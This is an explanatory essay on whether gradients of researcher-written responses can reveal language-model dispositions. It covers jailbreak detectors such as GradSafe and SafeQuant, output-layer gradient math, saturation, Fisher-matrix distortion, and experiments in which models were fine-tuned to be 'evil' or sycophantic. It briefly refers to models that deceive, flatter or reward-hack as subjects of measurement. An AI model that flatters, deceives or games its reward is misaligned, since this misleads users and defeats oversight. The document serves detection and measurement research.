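# How far gradients on fixed responses measure a language model's dispositions

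## Reading a disposition from the gradient of a fixed response

A language model's disposition is its tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of situations, for example to refuse dangerous requests, flatter the user, or deceive. Researchers usually measure dispositions by letting a model write responses and grading them. This works, but it takes many responses and can miss behaviour that only a rare prompt would bring out. In another approach, the researcher writes a response in advance, feeds it to the model as if the model had produced it, and computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely. The result is a gradient, a very long list of numbers that differs from model to model. If models with different dispositions need different changes, the gradient could indicate what a model is disposed to do.

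But the gradient also depends on the response's wording and length, how the researcher compressed the gradient, and which family the model comes from. A signature could perfectly separate honest models from deceptive ones in some sample because the deceptive ones all descend from the same parent model.

### From text to gradient

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every position it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) describes writing a response as a sequence of classification problems, one per position, with the whole vocabulary as the possible answers. The loss on a response y to a prompt x adds up how badly the model does on those problems:

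L(y | x; θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and yₜ is the token at position t. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gives it probability 0.01. Some researchers divide the sum by the number of tokens.

A researcher can compute the loss of any text on any model whose parameters are available, whether or not the model would ever have written that text. At each position, the model receives the response so far, and the loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the next token in the response.

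The gradient, g, is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss, one for each parameter. If the parameters change by a small amount Δ, the loss changes by roughly the inner product g · Δ. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass through the network. Training would then move the parameters a small step against the gradient, which makes the response more likely. In the method discussed here, the researcher only records the gradient and leaves the model unchanged. The model can be finished or a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters saved during training, so researchers can repeat the measurement on one model as it learns.

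In full, the procedure runs like this:

1. Choose prompts and write a fixed response to each. A prompt with its fixed response is a probe. For flattery, the prompt might contain a mediocre poem and the response might praise it lavishly.
2. Run the model on the probe and compute the loss on the response tokens only. The prompt serves as context.
3. Backpropagate to get the gradient.
4. Compress it. For a model with seven billion parameters, each probe yields seven billion numbers. Researchers keep only some of the layers, or multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix (a random projection) to get a much shorter vector that roughly preserves inner products.
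5. Normalize it, usually by scaling the vector to length one. This discards the size of the gradient and keeps its direction.
6. Compare it with other gradients, usually by cosine similarity. This is the inner product of two vectors of length one; it runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

### GradSafe and SafeQuant

The clearest early case is a detector for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safety training. In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) used the same response, "Sure", for every prompt. Their model was the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They reasoned that making "Sure" more likely after an unsafe request, but not after a harmless one, means undoing some of that training. The gradients for unsafe requests should therefore resemble one another on the parameters that the safety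 training depends on.

To find those parameters, they split every gradient matrix into its rows and columns, about 2.5 million slices in total. They used only four reference prompts, two unsafe (one asked for fake news about China) and two safe (one asked for a cake recipe). For each slice, they averaged the two unsafe gradients and measured the cosine similarity between each prompt's gradient and that average. They then subtracted the mean similarity of the safe prompts from that of the unsafe ones and kept the slices where the gap exceeded 1, which were 11.78% of the rows and 3.53% of the columns. Because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, the safe gradients on these slices must have pointed partly in the opposite direction, on average. A new prompt's score is the average similarity between its gradient and the unsafe average across the slices they kept.

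This was enough to outperform detectors built for the task. Xie and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and equals the share of unsafe prompts for a random one. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, GradSafe scored 0.755, against 0.635 for Llama Guard, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for this task on some 10,000 examples. On XSTest, which tests whether a detector mistakes safe prompts for unsafe ones, GradSafe scored 0.936 and Llama Guard 0.889. Asking the same Llama 2 chat model whether a prompt was safe worked much worse, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.37 on ToxicChat, against 0.71 for GradSafe. Much of GradSafe's performance depended on selecting slices of the gradient. Using whole gradients instead lowered the area on ToxicChat to 0.633.

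Two side experiments in *GradSafe* matter more for dispositions than its headline numbers. In one, Xie and colleagues changed the response used to compute the gradient. "I'm sorry" scored 0.914 on XSTest, almost as high as "Sure", while the uninformative "I" scored only 0.687. If agreeing and refusing pick out the same prompts, the gradient probably reflects whether safety training bears on the prompt rather than a leaning towards compliance. In the other experiment, they kept the prompts and response the same but replaced the chat model with the pretrained Llama 2, which had not gone through alignment training. The score fell to 0.574, when random guessing would give about 0.44. This is the best hint in the paper that such gradients carry information about how a model was trained, but it is only a hint, because the two checkpoints differ in a great deal besides their willingness to refuse.

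In *SafeQuant*, Padakandla, Babar and colleagues (2025) kept "Sure" as the fixed response but changed nearly everything after the backward pass. They took gradients from the last five blocks of the network. For each neuron, they marked the 200 connections with the largest absolute gradients with a 1 and all the others with a 0, which keeps the positions of the large gradients but discards the size and sign of every entry. They split this pattern into 16 blocks of columns, clustered each block down to 20 typical rows, and trained a classifier on the result.

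| Test set | GradSafe, F1 | SafeQuant, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| WordGame | 0.23 | 0.80 |

WordGame prompts replace harmful words with innocent ones, so safe and unsafe versions look much alike, and four reference prompts were evidently too few to tell them apart. Some of SafeQuant's advantage must come from its training data, because its classifier learned from labelled examples, which on WordGame followed the same template as the test prompts. Xie and colleagues also tested a trained version of GradSafe, which is the fairer comparison. It scored 0.725 on ToxicChat, still clearly below SafeQuant. Choosing the 200 connections at random, while keeping their gradient values, scored 0.76 on ToxicChat, so whatever separates safe from unsafe prompts seems to be spread widely over the gradient.

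### Varying the prompt, the model or the text

Both detectors keep the model fixed and vary the prompt, so they measure a property of prompts. To measure a disposition, a researcher has to keep the probes fixed and vary the model. The two uses are easy to confuse because their formulas are identical, but good results with prompts do not carry over to models. A prompt detector can rely on any regularity within one set of parameters, whereas two models may differ in every parameter, mostly for reasons unrelated to the disposition.

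Comparing two parameter gradients entry by entry also requires that their entries correspond. Checkpoints from one training run share a parameter layout, as do fine-tuned versions of one base model, but models from different families generally don't. For example, Wu, Zhao and Wang (2025) report in *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* that one matrix in the attention layers is 1,024 by 4,096 in Llama models and 1,024 by 2,304 in Gemma models. Cosine similarity is undefined for vectors of different lengths, so gradients from different families must first be mapped to a common space.

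A researcher can also keep one model and take gradients on text that the model wrote. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this to catch models that exploit flaws in their training reward. The text is already a sample of the model's behaviour, and the gradient supplements it. Success in this setting is therefore weak evidence that gradients are informative on a response the model might never write.

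The forum post *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes finding a trait in a model's parameters by fine-tuning one copy to show the trait and another to show the opposite, then subtracting one set of parameters from the other. A commenter suggested generating some output, computing its gradient as if for training, and taking the cosine similarity between that gradient and such a difference vector. (Training steps against the gradient, so a negative cosine would indicate a match, meaning that moving the parameters towards the trait would lower the loss on that output.) Someone replied that the idea was worth trying but worried, with low confidence, that the gradient from a single example and a single step is too noisy. They had run a quick check on a small Qwen model, computing similarities between weights after several training steps on the same batch. The similarities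 were high for vectors of that size, but lower than expected. Using a fixed response instead of a generated one would make the proposal a way to compare models, but the gradient could still be too noisy.

### What a signature would have to show

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call dispositions propensities. They define these as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, separate from capabilities, which concern what a model is able to do. The two are easy to mix up when the responses are fixed. A small model may give a cunning lie a low probability because it tends towards honesty or because it could not compose such a lie, and the loss is high either way. To deal with the same difficulty in ordinary testing, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote questions so easy that a wrong answer would suggest a bias rather than a lack of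 skill. They also checked that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, which is a reasonable test for any measure of a tendency.

Psychological measurement distinguishes reliability from construct validity. Reliability is how far a measurement repeats when incidental features, such as wording, change. Construct validity is how far it reflects the property it is meant to measure and not something correlated with that property. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. In an audit of Google's Gemini models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared verdicts on whether a model had refused with judges' ratings of how sycophantic, or flattering, it had been. No function of the refusal signal accounted for more than 35% of the variance in the ratings. Adjusting the threshold cannot fix this, because the refusal signal doesn't capture most of the variation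 in the ratings.

Applied to gradient signatures, these ideas come down to four tests:

1. The signature repeats across wordings. If a paraphrase of the response, or a switch to multiple choice, changes which models look alike, the signature is measuring the text.
2. It tracks the disposition. Models with more of the tendency should score higher, in order, and a model that acquires the tendency in training should move in the expected direction.
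3. It ignores what is not the disposition. Models that differ only in capability, in lineage or in how long their answers tend to be should get the same reading.
4. It predicts generated behaviour. A model whose signature indicates flattery should flatter when it writes freely, on prompts that played no part in building the signature.

The check against generated text is needed, even though avoiding generation was half the attraction. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of the phrase "I can't" as a stand-in for refusal in a small Llama model, and compared it with 11,000 responses that the model had generated. Although the phrase accounted for about 88% of the refusals, the AUC, the probability that a random refused prompt scores above a random answered one, was only 0.764, where chance is 0.5. This was an easy case, because the phrase is short, the model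 often writes it, and the measure was a plain log-probability. A gradient on a paragraph that no model under test would write is a less direct measure of what the model generates.

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have run the whole design, which would give the same fixed responses to a population of models, take parameter gradients on them, and check the signatures against what each model generates. The nearest in scale is *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which put 1,200 multiple-choice questions to 239 models and took gradients of the log-probability of each fixed answer option. It took these gradients with respect to the vectors that represent the words of the question, which avoids the problem of mismatched parameters. It then checked the signatures against documented family relationships and benchmark scores, neither of which is a disposition. Wu and colleagues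 gave 58 models the same noise as input, with no response, and sorted the models into families with 94% accuracy. If anything, both results are a reason for caution, because they show how easily gradients reveal a model's ancestry.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tested a measure of parameter changes against behaviour, but did not use gradients of fixed responses. They fine-tuned four models on mixtures with a known share of harmful compliance and measured how far the parameters moved from the original model. Their score places that movement between the average movements from purely harmful and harmless training. Its rank correlation with the share of harmful examples was 0.986 to 0.992. When they kept the harmful prompts but changed the target responses from compliance to refusal, the score stayed much lower, so it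 was not just detecting exposure to harmful requests. Across 300 checkpoints, the score also correlated with the success rate of jailbreak attempts, at 0.716 to 0.931 depending on the model. A gradient signature would need similar results. But their score measures the accumulated effect of past training and requires the original model, whereas the gradient of a fixed response describes one hypothetical step from the current model. That step may be very small if the model has already thoroughly learned to comply.

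## What the gradient of a fixed response contains

A signature is a compressed version of a gradient with billions of entries. At the model's output layer, the gradient has a short exact formula, and this formula shows which properties of the model and the text end up in a signature.

### One token at the output layer

To predict a token, the network reduces the text so far to a hidden state h, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers. The output layer multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to give a vector of scores z = Wh, one per token. The softmax function turns these scores into a vector of probabilities q, with qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

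Suppose the next token of the fixed response is y, and write p for the probability the model gives it. The loss on this token is

−log p = −z(y) + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the first term with respect to zᵢ is −1 if i is the response's token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second term is qᵢ. Over the whole vocabulary this gives the error vector

r = q − e

where e, the one-hot target, has a 1 at the response's token and 0 everywhere else. Because each score is the product of one row of W with h, the chain rule then gives the gradient for the output layer:

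∂L/∂W = r hᵀ

This is a matrix whose entry in row i and column k is rᵢhₖ. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity to trace which training examples influenced an output. Both factors are available once the model has read the text, so the method can skip backpropagation.

The formula shows how training on the response would change each row. The response's own token has the coefficient −(1 − p), so a step against the gradient moves its row towards h. Every other token has the coefficient qᵢ, so its row moves away from h in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Most of those probabilities are tiny. Ran and colleagues found that the response's token and the model's 128 most likely tokens together account for 99.6% of the squared length of r, although they make up about 0.24% of the vocabulary.

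The words of the response therefore directly affect the gradient. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) splits the gradient of one token's row, averaged over a batch of text, into two parts. The "softmax background" comes from the places where the model gave the token some probability, and the "label hits" come from the places where the text contains it. Early in training, the label hits often dominate for rare tokens. An unusual word in a fixed response would similarly produce a large entry that mostly reflects the researcher's choice of word.

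### Back through the layers and over the tokens

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) works out the vector that backpropagation passes from the output layer to the layers below. This vector is Wᵀr, a weighted sum of the rows of W, which serve as token embeddings. The response's token has weight −(1 − p), and every other token is weighted by its predicted probability. The vector therefore equals the average token embedding under the model's predicted probabilities minus the embedding of the response's token.

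At each weight matrix further down, the gradient for one position is again the product of two vectors: the input x that the matrix received on the way forward, and the error δ that arrives on the way back. The gradient for the whole text is the sum over positions,

∂L/∂(weights) = Σₜ xₜᵀ δₜ

The sum includes positions in the prompt, because the attention layers let later tokens use information from earlier ones. A text of 30 tokens yields at most 30 pairs of vectors per matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 30 pairs contain about 246,000 numbers, which determine all 16.8 million entries of the gradient.

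Katz and colleagues also looked at what these pairs contain in the feed-forward blocks, each of which has two matrices. The gradient of the first matrix consists of copies of the block's inputs, and the gradient of the second consists of the backward errors, which point towards the new target. They illustrate this with the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" and the target "Paris". Translated into words, the gradient of the first matrix corresponded to "team", which is what the block was representing at that point, and the gradient of the second to the target. Shortcut connections also carry the initial error vector directly to every block, so a researcher cannot get rid of the response's wording by keeping only the middle layers. (Their derivation leaves out normalization layers, which would change the details.)

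For all parameters at once, the gradient is

g = Σₜ Jₜᵀ rₜ

where Jₜ, the Jacobian, records how much each score at position t would change if each parameter changed. The gradient mixes three things. The size of rₜ reflects how surprised the model is by the token, Jₜ depends on what the model represents at that point, and the position of the −1 in rₜ depends only on which token the response uses. Once summed, they are hard to separate.

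This mixture affects every comparison between gradients. At the output layer, the inner product of two one-token gradients is (r · r′)(h · h′), the similarity of the errors times the similarity of the hidden states. Ran and colleagues used this measure on a small model, Pythia-410M, to rank seven sentences by their similarity to the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket". The paraphrase "Feline dozing on coverlet" came sixth, behind "Cat food, blanket orders" and ahead of only a sentence about the stock market. When they replaced r with Wᵀr, which treats tokens with similar embeddings as similar, the paraphrase rose to fourth, above both sentences that only shared words with the query. This is a single toy query, but the replacement also did better in their larger tests on tasks that depend on meaning. Similarly, two flattering replies in different words could have less similar gradients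 than a flattering reply and a candid one that use similar words.

### Three tokens, three models

When every model receives the same response, the shared wording makes the models look alike. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and the first opens a flattering reply. Model A gives that token a probability of 0.9 and model B gives it 0.1, and both split the rest evenly between the other two. Model C also gives it 0.1 but puts almost all the remaining probability on the second token. To isolate the error vector, assume that all three models have the same hidden state.

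| Model | Probabilities | Loss | Error vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 2.30 | −0.90, 0.45, 0.45 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 2.30 | −0.90, 0.85, 0.05 | 1.24 |

B's error vector is exactly nine times A's, so their cosine similarity is 1. Only the magnitude distinguishes the model that nearly always flatters from the one that seldom does, and scaling gradients to length one would remove that difference.

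The direction of the error vector reflects how a model distributes probability among the alternatives to the flattering token. C has a definite alternative, so its error vector has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with both A's and B's. Grouping the three models by direction would put A and B together and C apart, although B and C are the two that rarely flatter.

Cosine similarities between error vectors on a shared token also fall in a narrow range, from 0.5 to 1. Dividing an error vector by 1 − p gives a vector with −1 at the response's token and non-negative entries that sum to 1 elsewhere. Two such vectors have an inner product of at least 1, and neither is longer than √2, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.5, even if the two models have nothing in common except the token they were given. Differences in the hidden states can lower the similarity of the full gradients further, but they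 need not concern the disposition.

The direction of a longer response's gradient still reflects some information about the model's probabilities, because the sum weights each token's gradient by its own factor 1 − p. Suppose a model gives nine tokens of a response a probability of 0.99 and the tenth 0.1. The nine have factors of 0.01 and the tenth 0.9, so the sum is mostly the tenth token's gradient. A model that gives the low probability to a different token will have a gradient in a different direction, even after scaling. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives the same factor for reinforcement learning, where it lets improbable tokens dominate the updates. In a fixed response, though, the improbable token may just be unusual wording unrelated to the trait.

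### Saturation

The factor 1 − p also explains saturation, the shrinking of the gradient as the model becomes confident of the response. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that the length of the error vector lies between roughly 1 − p and √2 (1 − p). *ProFit* (2026) separately proves the lower bound of 1 − p and carries it over to the parameters through the Jacobian. Yu and colleagues note that the upper bound forces the parameter gradient towards zero as p approaches 1, but that a useful lower bound on the parameter gradient needs an extra assumption about the Jacobian. A small parameter gradient therefore does not prove that the model is confident.

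The gradient of a fixed response shrinks as the model's probability for each token approaches 1. This makes dispositions harder to measure, because the models that reach this point are the ones that have the trait. If fine-tuning has raised every token of a flattering reply to a probability of 0.999, the small remaining gradient depends on how the model splits the other 0.1% among alternative tokens.

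Yu and colleagues remove the factor by changing the loss. In place of −log p they use the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)), which compares the response's token with everything else the model might have said. Its derivative with respect to the scores is −1 for the response's token and qᵢ / (1 − p) for the others. This gives an exact relation for each token:

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

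The direction is the same under both losses, and only the negative log-odds keeps its size when p approaches 1.

They tested the change on data attribution, the task of finding the training documents behind a model's answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same made-up token, so they knew which documents taught each fact. The simplest method scores a document by the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of the question and answer. In one hard setting, each fact had 50 documents, and the training data included distractor lines that copied the question's wording but concerned another function. With the ordinary loss, 1% of the right documents appeared among the top 50. Scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, switching the loss raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across six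 attribution methods, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

This happens because the two losses give their highest scores to different tokens. One task taught rules for sorting objects into queues. In a sample document from that task, the ordinary loss gave the highest scores to the names of the objects. The negative log-odds gave them to the words that stated the outcome, and the document rose from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12. The new loss also did better in a retraining test on an existing benchmark. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that an attribution method called TRAK ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. Accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's standard scores and by 40% with the new loss.

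So the ordinary gradient can be small for the tokens a model has learned best. That probably holds for traits as well as facts, although these experiments covered only single-token answers. Using the negative log-odds as the loss avoids this saturation, but it also removes the dependence on p, the only quantity that distinguished the flatterer from the non-flatterer. In the three-token example, it gives A and B the same vector, (−1, 0.5, 0.5). This matters little in data attribution, where the aim is to rank documents for one model, but a researcher comparing models would have to record p separately.

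A forward pass already provides p and the loss. For one token, the length of the error vector is 1 − p times a number between 1 and √2, so it adds almost no information about the model's leaning beyond the loss. When p is small, the length is less informative than the loss. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.0001, their losses are 4.6 and 9.2, but their values of 1 − p are 0.99 and 0.9999. The gradient is therefore worth the extra computation only for what the Jacobian and the direction of the error add.

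### GRADIEND and the choice of target

Researchers have run into saturation when learning features from gradients. *GRADIEND* (2025) introduced a method that computes two gradients for a sentence with a missing word, one for the original word, such as "she", and one for an alternative, such as "he". A small network compresses the first gradient into a single number and uses that number to predict the difference between the two gradients. Changing the model's parameters by that difference shifts its choice of word.

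Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, applied the method to German definite articles (such as der, die and das). Language models usually give the right article such a high probability that the factual gradients were close to zero, and training became unstable. They therefore fed the network the gradient for the wrong article, to which the model had given a low probability. The learned number then correlated with the direction of the swap at 0.5 or above in all six models, and often above 0.9 in the German models that read text in both directions.

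It seems better to choose fixed responses that the model would not write, because their gradients are larger. But the gradients also level off, as the figures above show, so their size differs little among models that would not write the text.

Subtracting two gradients, as GRADIEND does, has a further consequence. Take two candidate tokens at the same position, with one-hot targets e₁ and e₂. The difference of their error vectors is

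(q − e₁) − (q − e₂) = e₂ − e₁

The model's probabilities cancel exactly. What is left after backpropagation is Jᵀ(e₂ − e₁), which describes how to change the parameters to favour one token over the other and contains nothing about which one the model favours now. A contrast between a flattering and a candid opening, which looks like a natural way to remove irrelevant features of the prompt, would remove the disposition at that token too. (After the first token the two responses have different contexts, and the cancellation is no longer exact.)

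A comparison by Drechsel and Herbold (2026), *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, fits this picture. They built features from activations, from gradients on activations and from gradients on parameters, in ten models and on 15 tasks such as telling apart pronouns or languages. Features built from activations were best at detecting the property, and features built from gradients were best at changing the model's output. They attribute this to activations reflecting whether a feature is present, while gradients encode how the objective would change. Measuring a disposition is closer to detection, so the result counts against signatures. It isn't decisive, because they detected properties of text within a single model at a time, whereas a signature is supposed to detect a property of the model.

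Features learned from gradients also depend on the words used to learn them. In *The GRADIEND Python Package* (2026), the same two researchers used gradients on positive and negative words to learn a sentiment feature in a small BERT model. The feature separated the training words clearly but held-out words less well.

### How the Fisher matrix distorts a trait

Even a gradient that reflects a trait strongly can point away from it. To see why, take the Fisher information matrix, which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) defines as the covariance of the loss gradients on samples drawn from the model itself. On such samples the average gradient is zero, a standard result that *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) states with its conditions. For one token it takes a line to check: if the model draws its tokens with probabilities q, then the average of e is q, and the average of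 q − e is zero. The covariance is therefore just an average of products,

F = E[g gᵀ]

For a unit vector u in parameter space, uᵀFu is the average squared slope of the loss along u. It is large in steep directions, where a small step changes the model's predictions a lot, and small in flat directions, where the same step hardly changes them.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, showed how this matrix interferes. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. To know exactly what the student should learn, they made the teacher by adding one vector Δ to the activations in most layers of Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B, which gave the model a preference for an animal such as cats. The student was the same model with the added vector set to zero. They computed the gradient of the student's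 loss on the teacher's number lists with respect to that vector.

Their derivation has three steps. A small Δ changes the student's scores at each position by JΔ. This changes the probabilities by ΛJΔ, where Λ is the covariance of the one-hot targets under the student's own predictions. The average error on the teacher's text is minus this change, and multiplying it by Jᵀ gives

−g ≈ JᵀΛJ Δ = FΔ

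with the last product averaged over positions. A step against the gradient thus moves along FΔ, which can be a very different direction from Δ. Suppose F multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, and the trait has a component of 0.1 along the steep direction and 1 along the flat one. The gradient then has components of 10 and 1, and its cosine similarity with the trait is only 0.20.

More data does not help, because averaging over more text only makes the estimate of FΔ more precise. Chen and colleagues checked this by comparing the gradient from ordinary training targets, which are single sampled tokens, with the gradient from the teacher's full probabilities, which have no sampling noise. The two gradients were nearly identical, and both aligned poorly with the trait. When they multiplied the gradient by a partial inverse of F, the alignment rose sharply for all five animals, which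 supports the explanation. The inversion is not yet a usable method, because they chose its strength using the known trait vector.

Training for many steps gradually undoes the distortion, starting with the steep directions. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities for only 500 number lists had recovered 99% of the trait in the steepest group of directions and 77% in the flattest after 10,000 steps. When the student trains on sampled tokens, taking more steps also amplifies the noise in the flat directions, and in this case more data does help. The error was lowest after 100 steps with 500 lists and after 190 steps with 1,000 lists. A signature is a single gradient, so this correction doesn't apply to it.

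The forum discussion's proposal to take the cosine similarity between a gradient and a vector of weight differences has this problem. A low similarity could mean that the trait is absent or that it lies in flat directions. Comparing the gradients of two checkpoints introduces a related distortion. If their parameters differ by a small Δ, their gradients on one response differ by about HΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Averaged over the model's own text, H equals F, but on a fixed response it differs from F in a way that depends on the text. Multiplying Δ by H usefully reduces the weight of parameter changes that do not affect the response, but it also reduces the weight of any part of the disposition that shows only in other situations.

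Correcting for F requires gradients on text sampled from the model, not only on the fixed responses. Using gradients on given text instead produces the empirical Fisher, which *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) points out has no direct interpretation as Fisher information. For this reason, Chen and colleagues estimated F from tokens sampled from the unmodified model.

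### Where the sign changes

A researcher who knows a direction for a trait could try to use the sign of the gradient along it to test whether the model has the trait. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, give the clearest evidence on this, although their gradients are with respect to activations, not parameters. They studied how Qwen2.5-7B changes when fine-tuned on responses written in an "evil" persona. Their trait vector v was the model's average activation on evil responses minus its average activation on non-evil ones. They measured the cosine similarity between v and the negative gradient, which is positive when the data push the activations towards the trait.

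Before fine-tuning, the value was 0.0122. They then added the trait vector itself to the activations at one layer with a strength ε, a technique that protects a model from learning the trait if the vector is present in training and removed afterwards. At ε = 2 the value was −0.0214, so the same text now pushed the activations away from evil. (These are tiny cosines, no larger than chance would often produce for a single token in a space of this size. They are informative only as averages over many tokens, and along a random direction the average was near zero.)

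The change of sign follows from the chain rule. Since the procedure adds εv at every position,

dL/dε = Σₜ ∇L(hₜ) · v

where ∇L(hₜ) is the gradient on the activations at position t. Along this line, the sum is zero where the loss is lowest. Below that strength the text calls for more of the trait direction than the activations contain, and above it for less. In the experiment, the loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, and the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. Grant and colleagues found the same agreement in 44 such curves with different vectors, data and prompts.

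The argument works equally well for a direction in parameter space, but the measurements may not carry over. A training step changes parameters that all positions share, so errors at other positions also affect how the activations at one position move. After one step on a sequence, the actual change in the activations had a positive cosine similarity with the negative gradient, but the two vectors clearly differed.

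### Reading a trait the model already has

The gradient's sign indicates whether the model has less or more of a trait than the response calls for. If a response is very flattering, a gradient that pushes towards flattery indicates that the model is less flattering than the response, and a gradient that pushes away from flattery indicates that it is more flattering. A gradient near zero indicates that the two roughly match, whatever the level of the trait. For example, a flattering model's own replies give a zero gradient on average, and so do a candid model's. The size of the gradient alone doesn't show whether the model has less of the trait than the text or more.

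Grant and colleagues tracked the value during fine-tuning. In the simplest case, with no protection, the signal for the trait disappeared as the model became evil, which is what this account predicts. The value fell from 0.0122 to −0.0041, and an AI judge gave the final model an evil score of about 92 out of 100.

Two other cases are less encouraging. For sycophancy, the value was already slightly negative (−0.0013) before fine-tuning, which should mean that the model had as much of the trait as the data called for. Yet training on those data brought its sycophancy score to 94. In the run that added the trait vector during training, the judged evilness rose to about 33, while the value measured without the vector rose from 0.0122 to 0.0308. That rise should mean that the model had moved further from the evil text, but its behaviour had moved closer to it. The model's activations had shifted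 away from the trait vector, so the gradient probably measured the change in that direction correctly, but that direction did not account for all of the behaviour.

Interventions on the gradient support this reading. When Grant and colleagues forced the component along v to push away from evil at every layer during one epoch of training, the evilness score ended at 0.5, compared with 90.0 in normal training. When they deleted the component, the score still reached 89.6. Setting the component's sign can therefore control the trait, but the model can also learn the trait without the component.

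A more informative design might use responses graded from candid to fawning and look for the grade at which the sign changes. This would place each model on a scale, much as varying ε located the lowest loss. It would still need a trait direction that accounts for the behaviour, and enough responses at each grade to keep one odd phrasing from determining where the sign changes.

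## Loss scale, response length and normalization

The same model and response can produce different gradient signatures, depending on whether researchers sum or average the loss over tokens and whether they adjust the gradient for the optimizer. These choices have nothing to do with the model's disposition, but they change the size of the gradient and sometimes its direction.

### Sums, masks and rounding

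For a single response of T tokens, the averaged loss is the summed loss divided by T, so its gradient is T times smaller but points in the same direction. The choice of normalization affects the direction once a researcher combines several probes. If one response has 10 tokens and another has 100, dividing the total loss by all 110 tokens gives the short response one eleventh of the weight, whereas averaging within each response first gives it half. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes two training runs that differ only in this choice, in which one model drifts towards concise answers and the other learns to ramble.

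The mask determines which tokens count towards the loss. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) sum the loss over only the completion when there is a prompt. If a researcher left a 50-token prompt in the loss for a four-token reply, most of the gradient would come from predicting the user's words. Formatting tokens distort the gradient less because a model is usually almost certain of them. Adding five to a ten-token reply hardly changes the summed gradient, though it cuts the averaged one by a third.

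Numerical precision matters most when gradients are small. The 16-bit format FP16 rounds numbers well below 0.00000006 to zero, so training software often multiplies the loss by a large constant and later divides the gradient by it. A gradient norm (the vector's length) measured before that division is too large by the same factor. Another 16-bit format, BF16, has a wider range but keeps only two or three significant digits. It rounds a probability of 0.999 to exactly 1, which would erase the error on a token the model predicts almost with certainty. Software usually avoids this by computing the loss in 32 bits, but the rest of the network may still run in BF16.

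*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) tests a case where the correct gradient is known. When a position can attend to only one token, the gradient for its query vector must be zero, because changing the query cannot change the output. Rounding broke the identity behind this result in six of 96 outputs. Such errors are probably minor for ordinary gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) that floating-point and similar hardware effects accounted for a relatively small part of the total error in data attribution.

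### Raw and Adam-adjusted gradients

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which do not step straight along the gradient. Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. The Adam-adjusted gradient of a probe is the step Adam would take if the probe came next in training. Leaving out some constant corrections, it is

Γ = m′ / (√v′ + ε), where m′ = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v′ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

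with every operation applied to each parameter separately. With the common setting β₁ = 0.9, the probe's own gradient has a weight of only 0.1 in m′, and the rest comes from earlier training batches. Two unrelated probes can therefore have similar adjusted gradients because they share the same m. The formula also makes the choice between summing and averaging matter for a single response, since multiplying g by a constant leaves m unchanged and so changes the direction of Γ.

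Accounting for the optimizer improves predictions of what training will do. Deng and colleagues removed one example from one training step, reran the remaining steps and measured how the loss on other text changed. For GPT-2 trained with AdamW, the rank correlation between predicted and true changes was 0.37 when the predictions assumed plain gradient descent and 0.73 when they accounted for AdamW.

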